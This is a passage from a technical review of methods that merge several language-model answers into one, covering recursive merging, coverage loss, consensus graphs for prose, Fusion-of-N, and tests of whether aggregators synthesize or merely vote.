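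The solver-only result also conflicts with Venkatraman and colleagues' warning about ordinary training, because here that training raised post-merge accuracy from 51.4% to 58.8%. Venkatraman's team ran ten rounds of merging instead of one and used different training problems, so ordinary training may hurt accuracy only over many rounds. It makes sense to test a newly trained model on merging before assuming that a better solver is a better aggregator.

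### How correct solutions disappear

Each round of recursive merging discards the previous solutions, so a correct answer is lost unless at least one new solution repeats it. Suppose one of 16 solutions is right. Each subset of four has a one-in-four chance of including it, so about four of the 16 merging calls will have it as an input. If those calls produce the correct answer half the time, about two of the next 16 solutions will be right, and there is a 12% chance that none will. If they produce it only a tenth of the time, the chance that none will be right is 67%. These figures assume that a call never produces the correct answer when all four of its inputs are wrong.

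Coverage measures this loss. Venkatraman and colleagues found that the population's coverage stayed fairly stable on AIME and HMMT but fell by 6–8% on LiveCodeBench, even as the average solution improved. Singh and colleagues also saw coverage fall steadily on LiveCodeBench with GPT-OSS-20B and a small Qwen model. Their selection method, the pairwise tournament V1, keeps the original candidates and reached higher accuracy there with fewer model calls.

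A larger population protects rare solutions because it starts with more of them, but good ideas then take more rounds to spread. Larger subsets spread them faster, up to the limit of what the model can read. In Venkatraman and colleagues' tests, most of the benefit came from using two solutions per prompt instead of one, with little gain beyond three. They suggest that the model can't attend well to very long prompts. Four solutions of up to 8,192 tokens each can take nearly 33,000 tokens.

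AggLM makes the prompt much shorter by leaving out the candidates' long private reasoning, so eight solutions fit in about 16,000 tokens. Dropping duplicate answers would also save space. Ma and Zhang found that the five most common answers among 16 candidates included the correct one almost as often as the full set did. A prompt with one solution for each of those five answers would therefore rarely lose the correct answer. It would also hide the vote counts, so the aggregator couldn't simply follow the majority, but it couldn't use the information in those counts either.

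### Merging prose

With prose, an aggregator can combine good points from several responses. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues, 2025) does this with a consensus graph, which shows where five responses agree and differ. A program aligns the responses word by word, using an algorithm that biologists developed to compare proteins. Text that all five share becomes fixed points in the graph. Between these points, a second language model groups the differing passages by meaning. The program keeps each passage that appears in a large enough share of the responses. The second model then repairs the grammar, or declines to answer if too little text is left.

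This is a vote on passages instead of whole answers. With a threshold of 30%, a claim must appear in at least two of the five responses to be kept, so shared misconceptions remain in the new answer.

When a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters wrote biographies, 68% of the claims in an average response were true. Merging at this threshold raised that to 72% and left about 21 true claims per biography. The threshold matters more when the right response is to refuse. The same model supplied references for false scientific claims 76% of the time when asked. Merged responses did so 19% of the time at a threshold of 30% and 11% of the time at 50%.

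Asking a language model to write the consensus was less reliable than using the graph. It cut the rate on false references to 33%. But on questions with a false premise, it raised the share of responses that accepted the premise from 25% to 33%, while the graph reduced it to 14%. The graph is less promising for fiction, because the passages shared by all five responses to creative writing prompts averaged only about two words.

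Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) use a simpler method, Fusion-of-N, in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*. A large model reads all the candidates and writes one response, following instructions to use their best parts and leave out the worst. They compared it with best-of-N on demanding open-ended prompts in 11 languages, with five candidates per prompt and GPT-4o as the grader.

When Cohere's Command A, with 111 billion parameters, merged its own responses, its win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro was on average 3.8 points higher than with best-of-N. Merging did worse than best-of-N in Chinese and Arabic. When Command A merged responses from a model with 8 billion parameters, the average advantage was 8.0 points, but much of that may come from having a far stronger model write the final text, so the 3.8-point gain is the better guide to what merging adds. Both figures depend on a single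 automatic grader.

Model size matters more for merging candidates than for scoring them. A model with 4 billion parameters did worse when it merged the candidates than when it only scored them, and merging kept improving with size up to 111 billion parameters. Gains from adding candidates levelled off after about seven. The merging model also relied slightly more on the responses that came first, so it helps to shuffle them.

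A metric can score each candidate translation against a human reference, so the merged translation can be compared directly with the best candidate, which is the most any selector could achieve. In three of ten languages, the merged translation scored higher on average than the best of the five candidates, by 0.8 points in Chinese. People didn't grade these translations, though, and automatic translation metrics have previously shown gains that human raters didn't see.

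### Synthesis or a hidden vote

An aggregator that gives a correct answer may have combined steps from several candidates, counted the answers, picked the best candidate or solved the problem afresh. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases. In a test on geography questions, Khairi and colleagues merged responses from five models, and 58.6% of the merged answers were correct. The best of the five models scored 48.9% alone, and best-of-N scored 49.8%. But the test didn't include a majority vote, so the aggregator may have gained much of its lead by following the most common answer.

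Majority voting fails on every problem where the correct answer is outvoted. On 140 such problems, *PoTRE* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered the correct answer 41% of the time, and the lowest rate among the models tested was 22%. All of these rates are better than voting's zero, but the lower ones may be no better than choosing a candidate at random, which would succeed 25% of the time if two of eight candidates were right.

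A recovery rate also leaves out the correct majority answers that the aggregator overturns. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives both figures for GSM8K. A model that solved the problems again was right on 35% of those with a correct minority answer, but wrong on 23% of those with a correct majority answer. It would therefore lower overall accuracy unless there were at least about two problems with a correct minority for every three with a correct majority. A method that examined the points where the candidates' reasoning diverged recovered 65% of the correct minority answers and overturned fewer than 3% of the correct majorities. This method selects from the existing answers, so recovering a correct minority answer doesn't require writing a new one.

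The strictest test of writing a new answer is whether a model can solve problems where every candidate is wrong. Aggarwal and colleagues merged solutions from two small Qwen models over many rounds, and accuracy never exceeded the original coverage with four candidates (the share of problems with at least one correct candidate). They conclude that the models can't build a correct solution from wrong ones. Ghosh and colleagues used consensus graphs to find doubtful steps in mathematics solutions, removed solutions with errors and had the model write an answer from the rest. This beat a majority vote in three of four tests, by up to 6 points, but it also never exceeded coverage.

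These averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because an aggregator could solve a few problems that no candidate solved, fail more that some candidate did solve, and still average below coverage. An average above coverage can also mislead. In the ParaGator experiments, the model trained only as an aggregator solved 31.5% of problems after three merges, above its initial four-candidate coverage of 27.4%. But each problem had 32 sampled solutions, so repeated merging could draw on correct solutions outside any one group of four. The right comparison is with coverage of the whole pool on each problem.

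It is harder to rule out that AggLM solves the problems afresh. Zhao and colleagues also had it merge solutions that Qwen3-1.7B had written with reasoning turned off. On HMMT 2024, AggLM solved 17.0% of the problems, slightly above the candidates' coverage of 16.1%. But AggLM itself reasons before it answers, and a single attempt by Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning on solved 22.5%. On the other three contests, one attempt with reasoning on beat the merged answer by 10 to 21 points.

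Individual examples come closer to showing synthesis. In one from Venkatraman and colleagues, the task was to add up the divisors of 9! that end in 1. Only one of the four candidates ruled out even divisors, and only one named the formula for finding the prime factors. The merged solution used both and set out the remaining cases in a table that no candidate had. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, all eight candidates were wrong, with answers including 15, 28 and 508, but AggLM reached the correct answer, 510. They don't report how often this happens. To find out, researchers would need to count the correct merged answers on such problems and compare that count with the results of new attempts by the same aggregator, at the same length, without the candidates in its prompt.
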